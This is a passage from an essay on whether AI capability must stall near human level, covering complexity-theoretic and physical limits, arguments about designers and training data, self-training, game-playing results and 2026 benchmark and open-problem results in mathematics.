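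Cryptographers look for problems whose typical instances are hard. A common type of cipher has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and a supercomputer that tried 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Unless the cipher has a hidden flaw, Adams is right that intelligence won't help anyone guess the key, but people can't guess it either. A clever attacker would probably steal the key instead.

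### A claimed proof that machines can't learn to be like us

A more ambitious argument from complexity concerns whether AI can reach the human level at all. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". Neerlandistiek (2024) summarises the theorem more cautiously, saying that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) without additional assumptions about the class of models.

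Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the formal version. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behaved in them. She has to find a program A, below a certain length, that does slightly better than random guessing:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

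Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours suitable in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour is suitable, and ε is a small margin. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't even have to work every time. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable under such generous conditions, it must be at least as hard in real life.

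The proof starts from a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. Someone gives you pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and you have to tell whether some short, fast program always predicts y from x or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You are promised that one of the two is true. If Dr Ingenia had a method that always worked, you could give her the pairs as if they were situations and behaviours. You would know that the pairs had a pattern if her method found a program that beat chance, and you could conclude that they had none if it kept failing. That would solve the intractable problem, so her method can't exist.

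Guerzhoy objects that the pairs can come from almost any source, whereas Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured; chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A method that exploited this structure could succeed on people and fail on arbitrary pairs. So the proof shows that no method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

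Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out things machines can already do. If we replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the mathematics stays the same, and we get a "proof" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, which a neural network did in 2012. We could equally well "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-complete. If every clause has only two parts, a computer can solve the formula quickly.

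Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is achievable. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and a reason no learning method could suit it, and he thinks both would be very hard to supply. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from our own existence. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures were intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, so this argument doesn't show that the task is easy, but it makes a proof of impossibility look unlikely.

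Even a successful proof would only show that machines learning from examples can't reach human level at behaving like people. It wouldn't rule out machines surpassing us at designing proteins or proving theorems, which they don't have to do the way humans do.

### What matter and energy allow

Physics also sets maximums on computation, and we can compare them with the brain. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

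E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At body temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The limit applies only to erasure, and the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid nearly all erasure by keeping its steps reversible.

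Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy to estimate how fast a computer running the right software would have to be to match the brain's performance. He thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. If each operation erases 100 bits, 10¹⁵ operations a second is about 1/70,000 of the rate that Landauer's limit allows for a machine with the brain's power supply and temperature. Machines can also use far more power than a brain does. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts uses as much power as a million brains.

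Estimates of memory vary even more. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from the sizes of synapses that each could store about 4.7 bits, which would give roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in total. The psychologist Thomas Landauer measured how much people remember from reading, pictures and other material, and concluded in 1986 that they retain only about 10⁹ bits over a lifetime.

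The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 the most computing that one kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume could do. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can change from one distinct state to another, and the limit depends on the system's energy. If all the energy in the kilogram, given by E = mc², went into computing, it could perform 4E/h operations a second, or about 5 × 10⁵⁰, where h is Planck's constant. Based on the number of states the matter could be in, Lloyd calculated that it could store about 10³¹ bits. Such a computer would be hotter than the centre of the sun, and nobody knows how to build one. It would be 5 × 10³⁵ times faster than Carlsmith's central estimate of the speed needed to match a brain.

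### Why more operations needn't mean more ability

How much a machine gains from being 5 × 10³⁵ times as fast as a person depends on the task, so this ratio does not measure how much more intelligent the machine could be. If a task takes 2ⁿ steps, the extra speed raises the largest n the machine can handle by only about 119. In noughts and crosses, it gives no advantage against a careful adult. The extra speed enormously increases what the machine can do only when the number of steps grows slowly, as with n or n².

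The method matters as well. Walsh, adapting an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who expects computing power alone to produce intelligence. But it applies much less to a machine that already has human-level methods, since an engineer who thinks faster can do a great deal with the extra time.

Walsh also describes how a machine could improve itself forever and still get almost nowhere. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the total might go like this:

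1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

If a machine started at human level, first improved by half that level, and then made gains that were each half the last, it would never exceed twice human level. The height of this ceiling depends entirely on the numbers chosen. With the same first gain, the limit would be six times human level if each gain were nine-tenths of the last, and there would be no limit if the gains didn't shrink. Walsh offers the series as an illustration and doesn't claim that one-half is the true figure. He also quotes Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, who argued that science slows down because each advance demands more specialised knowledge. This is partly because people can learn only so much in a career, so a machine with a larger memory might slow down less.

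We could avoid counting operations and measure ability directly. Marcus Hutter, who wrote *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence for this reason. The measure he uses there, which he developed with Shane Legg, gives an agent π this score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the agent's expected reward in each, and K is the environment's algorithmic information.

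At every moment, AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest score, considers all the programs that could be producing what it observes. It gives each program of length l a weight of 2⁻ˡ and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, partly because the computer would have to solve the halting problem to determine which programs ever produce an output.

Even this maximum depends on which programming language is used to measure the programs. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice can ruin AIXI's behaviour. With such a language, AIXI starts out assigning a near-certain probability of disaster to any unusual action, so it never tries one and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate.

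Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. It searches only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per decision, and each of its own decisions takes roughly t × 2ˡ steps. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running since the Big Bang, would have performed about 2 × 10⁶⁸ operations. Even if t were 1, that would be enough for only one decision using programs of up to about 227 bits, the length of 28 letters of text. A brain running on 20 watts makes far better decisions in a second because it uses shortcuts suited to its world instead of searching blindly. Nobody knows how to calculate how much better the best possible shortcuts would be than the brain's.

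## Whether a machine can exceed the people and data that made it

If the limit on machines came from humans, it would not be a coincidence for machines to stop near human level. People design AI systems and wrote most of the text those systems learn from, so perhaps no machine can surpass its designers or its training data.

### Ewert on designers and their machines

Winston Ewert, in *Programmer*, an excerpt from his chapter in a 2023 book, argues that designers can build only machines weaker than themselves. He accepts that human problem-solving is a kind of computation, and he treats problems as questions about halting. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is false exactly when a program that searches for a counterexample eventually stops. People can answer some of these questions but not others, so Ewert calls the human mind a partial halting detector. His argument goes roughly like this:

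1. To build an intelligent machine is to build another partial halting detector.
2. The designer has to know that the new detector gives no wrong answers.
3. This is itself a halting question, because a program could search the detector's answers for a mistake and stop if it found one.
4. By Turing's proof, no detector can settle this question about itself or about a stronger detector.
5. So designers can build only detectors weaker than themselves.

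Ewert concludes that AI will never match us and that no AI can build a better successor. He also applies the argument to evolution and infers that the human mind came from an intelligence that doesn't compute. In the Intelligent Design the Future podcast episode *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026), he says the step from Turing's proof to these conclusions is his own. He also predicts that AI will keep getting closer to human level without passing it.

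The claim that a machine can't exceed its makers is partly right, because a consistent designer can't prove, from its own axioms alone, that a machine it knows to be at least as strong never makes mistakes. Suppose the designer reasons from a set of axioms T, and T proves both that a new halting detector makes no mistakes and that it repeats everything T can prove about halting. If T were inconsistent, it would prove falsehoods about halting, and the detector would repeat them. T would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem no consistent T can do.

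But people build things without proving that they are free of mistakes, so step 2 fails. Nobody knows whether the Turing machine Antihydra halts. A designer could still build two detectors that differ only in their answer for Antihydra, and one of them would be right about something no person can settle. Ewert says in Mind Matters' *The Human Mind's Sophisticated Algorithm And Its Implications* (2025) that we can always extend a detector by adding new patterns, but he replies that the designer must know the addition is correct, and that anyone who knows this is "already that intelligent". His reply is fair for Antihydra, because we can't tell which detector is right. It fails wherever testing a machine is easier than doing its job, as in chess, where a weak player who can't judge a grandmaster's moves can still see who won.

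Designers can also gain just by giving a machine more time. A student could write a program that lists every proof in ZFC until it finds one that settles whether a given program halts. Anyone who trusts ZFC can trust this program, and with enough time it would settle every halting question that anyone will ever settle from those axioms. In Ewert's terms it is no stronger than the student, who could do the same work by hand if given the idealised clerk's endless time.

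### What a program can add to its input

A second argument uses algorithmic information, where K(x) is again the length of the shortest program that prints x. If a program f turns an input x into an output f(x), then:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. This holds because we can print the output by combining the shortest program for x with f and a short instruction to apply f to x. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that this appears to rule out creating new information by computing. If people write the learning program and collect the data, the trained system contains hardly more information than they put in.

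Even if this sum were a ceiling, it would be far above any one person. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. If each token added only one bit, the total would be about 15,000 times the 10⁹ bits that Thomas Landauer estimated a person retains over a lifetime.

A machine can also exceed the sum by tossing coins. The extra bits are useless, so we need to measure information about something in particular. The computer scientist Leonid Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, uses this definition of the information that a and b share:

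I(a : b) = K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b)

The information that a sequence a contains about a specific sequence b is the number of bits we save by describing the two together rather than separately. Neither computing, chance, nor any mixture of them can noticeably increase it. Levin thinks it reasonable to assume that no physical process can either. If so, the limit applies to human mathematicians as much as to computers.

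The halting problem shows where this limit matters. A table of which of 2ⁿ programs halt has 2ⁿ entries but, as *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) notes, contains only about n bits of information. If you know only how many of the programs halt, you can rebuild the table by running them all until that many have stopped, because the rest never will. For programs of up to a few thousand bits, this number would settle Goldbach's conjecture and many other open problems. If Levin is right, nobody can obtain the number for large n, whether by calculation, inspired guessing or any other method.

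### Perfect chess from a short program

For most tasks, though, an enormous amount of skill needs very little information. Consider a chess program that gives every position a value by three rules:

1. If the game is over, the value is 1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won.
2. If it is White's turn, find the value after each legal move and take the highest.
3. If it is Black's turn, do the same and take the lowest.

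A chess game can't go on forever, because it is drawn after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. So the program always finishes, and if it picks a move with the best value each time, it plays perfectly. The program's rules and the rules of chess fit into a few kilobytes, so a complete list of its moves in every position would contain only some tens of thousands of bits of algorithmic information. A beginner could write the program, and no player, human or machine, could do better than it against perfect opposition.

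Computing perfect play for all of chess by visiting every position would take far too long. Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so a supercomputer that processed 10¹⁸ a second would need 5 × 10²⁶ seconds to visit each one once, or about a billion times the age of the universe. But programs have computed perfect play for the end of the game. In 2012 a team in Moscow completed tables of perfect play for positions with seven pieces. In one of these positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. The tables took up about 140 terabytes, although a short program and the rules of chess determine every entry.

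The inequality leaves out running time. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a row of boxes with a prize in one of them. If there are 1,024 boxes, the row fixes the prize's location, which is 10 bits of information. A searcher who has had time to open half of them has only 5.5 bits on average. More time gives the searcher more information without adding any to the row.

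Finzi and colleagues measured how much a learner with limited computing power can learn from such calculations. They took rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated them 48 times with a rule that looks only at a cell and its two neighbours. Then they trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With one rule, the models soon learned all there was to learn. With another, they made no progress because they couldn't distinguish the results from random ones. With a third, they kept improving as training went on. The three rules are about equally short, so their length didn't determine how much the models could learn.

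### Predictors that nobody can certify

Some kinds of skill do need a long program. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that read the start of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. For any predictor p, a program only slightly longer than p can run it and print the opposite of each prediction. So if p learns every sequence with complexity up to n, then, for some constant c:

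K(p) ≥ n − c

Legg also proved that such predictors exist for every n and need only slightly more than n bits. But he found that beyond a certain n, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. The proof adapts Chaitin's, replacing complex strings with powerful predictors. Legg estimated that this limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

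He concluded that mathematical analysis can't discover these predictors and that the work must become mainly experimental. The predictors still exist, and someone could build one even though the theorem prevents them from proving how good it is. Nobody could prove that a human brain was this powerful either.

The theorem also matters less in practice than it seems to. Legg showed that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. Even at 300 digits, no supercomputer could complete that many steps in the age of the universe. So if only a complex predictor can learn a sequence, no real computer could keep producing that sequence for long. Like the perfect chess program, the short predictor has enough information but is hopelessly slow.

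### Learning from human work

A language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote. The best possible predictor would give each continuation the probability that human writers would produce it, so it seems that the model can become at most as good as those writers.

Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Finzi and colleagues use an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a detective story names the murderer. The author could choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, while a reader who predicts the name has to solve the case. Similarly, anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that predicts the primes has to factor the product. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid some digits of the input to a calculation, so the model had to work them out. With a few digits hidden,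 it learned more structure than when it could see the whole input. Each additional hidden digit multiplied the computation needed, so gaining skill this way can take a very large amount of computation.

A model can also combine the work of many people. Suppose 25 doctors each diagnose 70% of cases correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A model that always gives their most common diagnosis is right at least 98% of the time. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in chess, where a model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500. Combining answers this way doesn't help when most people make the same mistake, because the model will make it too.

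### Models that train on their own output

If human work runs out, a model could produce its own training data. Zenil and colleagues explain why this achieves nothing if the model only imitates itself. Let Q be the probabilities the current model gives to each possible text, and R those of its successor. If the successor learns from text the current model has written, its expected error is:

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

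H(Q) measures how unpredictable the current model is and does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the current model. It is zero only if the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

Copies get worse when each is made from a limited number of samples. In a simplified version, each generation draws N samples from the one before and uses their frequencies as its own probabilities. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random draws differ, then falls on average by 1/N of its current value per generation. If N is 100, on average 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations and about 0.004% after 1,000.

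Even a small amount of outside data can correct an error. Suppose each generation mixes its predecessor's probabilities with the true ones, and the share of true probabilities in the mix is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. The original error shrinks towards zero even though the share does too. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

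Real language models often do better than pure imitation because they can sometimes identify which of their own answers are good. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested how much models can improve this way. Simple methods without outside supervision generally performed 8–13% below training with known correct answers, although one method reached 98.5% of that training's performance with a 12-billion-parameter model. Self-training mostly made the models better at choosing answers they could already find. It could raise the share of problems they solved on the first attempt, but it hardly changed the share they solved at least once in 32 attempts.

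*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) models this process using the gap between how well a language model solves problems and how well it checks solutions. The paper uses training results to estimate where improvement will stop. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also identifies unreliable internal feedback as the main obstacle, and reports that when models refine their own text, the gains usually stop within a few rounds.

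The checking can itself get worse. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model judged conversations by criteria it inferred for itself. Its judgements deteriorated over training because its criteria drifted, even though the conversations stayed the same. The paper argues more generally that a model can't systematically add to what it knows about its target through a closed loop, which has no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment and no fixed checker.

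These results compare self-trained models with correct answers or with their own earlier versions. They don't show that improvement stops at human level, and a model already far better than people could stop improving in the same way.

### What comes in from outside

A system can also get information that its designers never had. A machine that opens a combination lock by trying its 10,000 possible settings learns about 13 bits of information that nobody gave it. Its guesses can be random because the lock rejects the wrong ones. Experiments and observations also provide new information. Other checks add little information but sort good ideas from bad. Zenil and colleagues point out that a proof checker can reject a false proof however confident the model is, and that a timer can show whether a rewritten program runs faster. Models can improve in these ways even if they write all their own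 training data.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by starting with random play and then playing millions of games against itself. It used a neural network to guide its search for good moves, and after each batch of games it adjusted the network to better predict the search's choices and the winner. It found moves its designers could not have played, and Finzi and colleagues cite it as a system that became superhuman without using any human games.

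Ewert complains that programs meant to demonstrate evolution often already contain the answer. He is right about his best-known example, in which the biologist Richard Dawkins evolved a line from *Hamlet* by scoring each phrase on its similarity to that line. But AlphaZero's code contained only the rules of chess, including how to determine the winner, and no list of good moves.

Biological evolution had no designer and no human data. Mutations changed genes at random, and the environment determined which changes spread. Over about the past three million years, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size. Ewert denies that such a simple process could have produced the human mind, because he holds that the maker of a mind must be able to verify it. But natural selection worked without verifying anything, since animals whose brains worked badly left fewer offspring.

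Chess and survival both provide a test that the learner can't alter. Zenil and colleagues note that open-ended science is harder, because a system has to decide what to measure and which experiments would distinguish one theory from another. It may also have to improve the standards it uses to judge its own work. If it is the only judge of those standards, it can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. A system with no new observations and no reliable check may well stall, as human scientists would if they could never run another experiment. Where it stalls depends on what it has learned and how well it can check itself, so it could stall below people in one field and far above them in another.

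## Measured results in games and mathematics

We can measure how far machines get before they stall. The best fields to check are those where the general problem is provably too hard for any computer, or where no procedure can solve it at all. If limits shared by people and machines kept machines close to human ability, we would expect to see it there.

### Chess

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that working out who wins from a given chess position takes exponential time in the worst case, if the board can be any size and the number of pieces grows with it. J. M. Robson soon proved the same for checkers and for Go under Japanese rules. These results follow from the time hierarchy theorem, so they don't depend on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP. They mean that no program can play any of these games both perfectly and quickly on boards of every size.

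People cope by using shortcuts, and so do programs. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. If there were a ceiling just above humans, later programs would have stayed at about that level, and the best players would still win some games against them. We can check this using Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

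E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 0.91 points per game, and one rated 800 points above can expect about 0.99. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest official rating any person has had. Volunteers who run tournaments between programs rate recent versions of Stockfish, a free chess program, at roughly 3650. Taken at face value, these ratings put Stockfish about 770 points above Carlsen at his best, the same gap as between him and a good club player. He could expect a little over one point from 100 games against it.

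The two ratings come from separate groups of players, so the gap between them could easily be wrong by a hundred points or more. Direct evidence is scarce because people have mostly stopped playing serious matches against programs. In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost two games to the program Deep Fritz and drew four. In 2016 another program, Komodo, played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a pawn or a similar advantage at the start of each. Komodo won one and drew the other three.

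Chess may well have a ceiling that programs are now approaching. The strongest programs draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so testers make them start from unbalanced openings. But that ceiling would be hundreds of rating points above the best human.

### Why a small lead can be decisive

Elo ratings measure results, which can greatly magnify small differences in the quality of play. Suppose each player makes 40 moves, and a player loses if they make a serious mistake and their opponent makes none. Anna avoids serious mistakes on 99% of her moves and a machine avoids them on 99.9%. They would score almost equally on a test that marked single moves. But Anna is the only one to make a serious mistake in about 32% of games, and the machine is the only one in fewer than 3%. The machine therefore wins about 12 of every 13 games that aren't drawn.

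Even if machines could play only slightly better moves than people, they could still win nearly every decisive game. A lopsided record therefore doesn't prove that the winner understands the game far better. We also can't extrapolate from a 770-point lead to a task such as diagnosing a patient, where no opponent exploits each small mistake.

### Go and checkers

Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions on the standard board. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. The next year, AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero more than 1,400 Elo points higher than that version. Machine play could therefore improve well beyond the level at which it first beat a top professional.

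A machine can be far above people on average and still fail in positions that a person would handle easily. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The opponent won most of its games by luring KataGo into a mistake about encircled groups of stones, though it was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

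Checkers left machines much less room to surpass the best human player. Marion Tinsley lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 1992 he played the program Chinook, winning four games, losing two and drawing 33. Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, and his colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, after a computation that had started in 1989 and at times used 200 computers. No machine can do better than draw against perfect play, and Tinsley rarely did worse than draw, so checkers comes close to having a ceiling just above humans.

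Checkers and chess are both exponentially hard when generalized to boards of any size. The best humans came close to perfect play in checkers but are far below it in chess, so we can't infer from the hardness proofs how close people are to perfect play.

### Problems with known answers

We can make a similar comparison in mathematics, because no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a test of original, mostly private problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 is the most difficult group. A model taking the test can run code while it works, and a program checks its final answer.

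When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best models scored about 5%. AI World put the leader, OpenAI's o4-mini, at 6.3%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

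Part of the jump may have come from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven others. If the expected answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old set. Errors in a test can therefore make scores level off, and we could mistake that plateau for a limit on the models.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions before the repairs. This doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI couldn't see, but that doesn't rule out an advantage for Astra.

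Nobody has measured how well people do on Tier 4 under similar conditions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the closest comparison, a 2025 competition on 23 problems from the easier tiers. About 40 strong mathematics students and specialists formed eight teams and had four and a half hours. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and o4-mini solved 22%. The teams' combined solutions covered 35%, including every problem that o4-mini solved. The teams might have done better with more time, and none had a specialist in every field the problems covered.

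The model that matched those teams solved about one in sixteen Tier 4 problems, and about 14 months later another model solved nearly all of them. Machines therefore didn't stop at the level of a small team working for an afternoon. But someone had to know the answer to every problem before it could go into the test, so even a perfect score can't show that a machine has gone beyond what mathematicians collectively know. Testing that requires problems nobody has solved.

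### Sixty-eight problems nobody had solved

Claims about open problems need careful checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the many hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that solved them. Even when a solution is new, a company may announce its successes without saying how many problems its model failed to solve.

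*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI models on a set of problems fixed in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He picked only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

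GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then spent much more on further attempts, and Astra solved three more, for a total cost of over $220,000. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any.

One of the extra three was a question that Erdős had worked on since 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets known before, the largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for suitable large n, the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like, so the conjecture is false. The cheapest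 solution cost $405, which was over the limit, so it didn't count towards the official score.

In these results, machines did a few things that no one had been able to do before, even with a whole civilisation's libraries and computers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls AI breakthroughs of this calibre "real but still fairly uncommon". The low score also partly reflects the effort of writing proofs in Lean. An 18-page AI proof of another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite.

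Incompleteness could in principle explain some of the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a conjecture may be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case no model could prove or disprove it from them. But in the official run, Astra's unsuccessful attempts all ended when the budget ran out, and it settled some conjectures once it had more money or another try.

The score doesn't rank Astra against mathematicians, because the set contains only problems that people had failed to solve. Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems, of which 652 were still open when he made his selection. People had solved most of the others, and nobody knows how many of those Astra could solve without having seen the solutions.

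### The October manuscripts

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results on 6 October 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people and machines together had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's release.

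Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean. A Lean proof removes the need to trust the model's reasoning. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of ten results, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

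Humans have to check the other proofs and have already found errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. If the 42% applies to the 372 groups of results, about 156 would still hold even if every proof without a Lean version were wrong.

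Not everything in these solutions is new. Scientific American found that two of the most exciting of the ten earlier results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without citing them properly. Two mathematicians also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. OpenAI denies this. Such disputes affect how much credit the machine deserves, but a solution that combines existing human ideas can still go beyond what any person had done with them.

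Finding proofs is also only part of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemma to prove is often much harder than proving it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Machines that prove limits on machines

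One of the October manuscripts contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the proof has a Lean certificate but that almost nobody had yet understood it. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years and found much of the manuscript unclear. If the proof is correct, a machine has proved a limit on all computers, including itself, that people had been unable to prove.

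The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many experts believed, says that the number of steps needed to solve SAT formulas with three-part clauses grows exponentially with the number of variables. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI claims to have disproved it with an algorithm that takes less than exponential time. OpenAI published a proof in Lean, and a group including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis is to check and explain it.

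Suppose a problem takes 2^√n steps instead of 2ⁿ. (This is only an illustration, and the claimed algorithm may be slower.) A million-fold speed-up would then raise the largest size a machine can handle from 50 to about 729, instead of to 69. P ≠ NP could still be true, and the problem would still become impractical at large sizes. But anyone who had used the hypothesis to argue for a cap on machines would have set the cap far too low.

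### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of part of a problem about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the full problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, requires proving that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no particles without mass. The physicist Peter Woit complained at the time, in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, that the announcement didn't make clear exactly what OpenAI had proved.

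Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists brought together by OpenAI accepted the proof of the first part on 10 November. They checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI hadn't released.

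The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no similar foundation for the second part of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If he is right, machines may slow down where people have left them little to build on, but they would still have finished a proof that mathematicians had left incomplete for decades.

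## Forecasting and persuasion, where people may already be near the maximum

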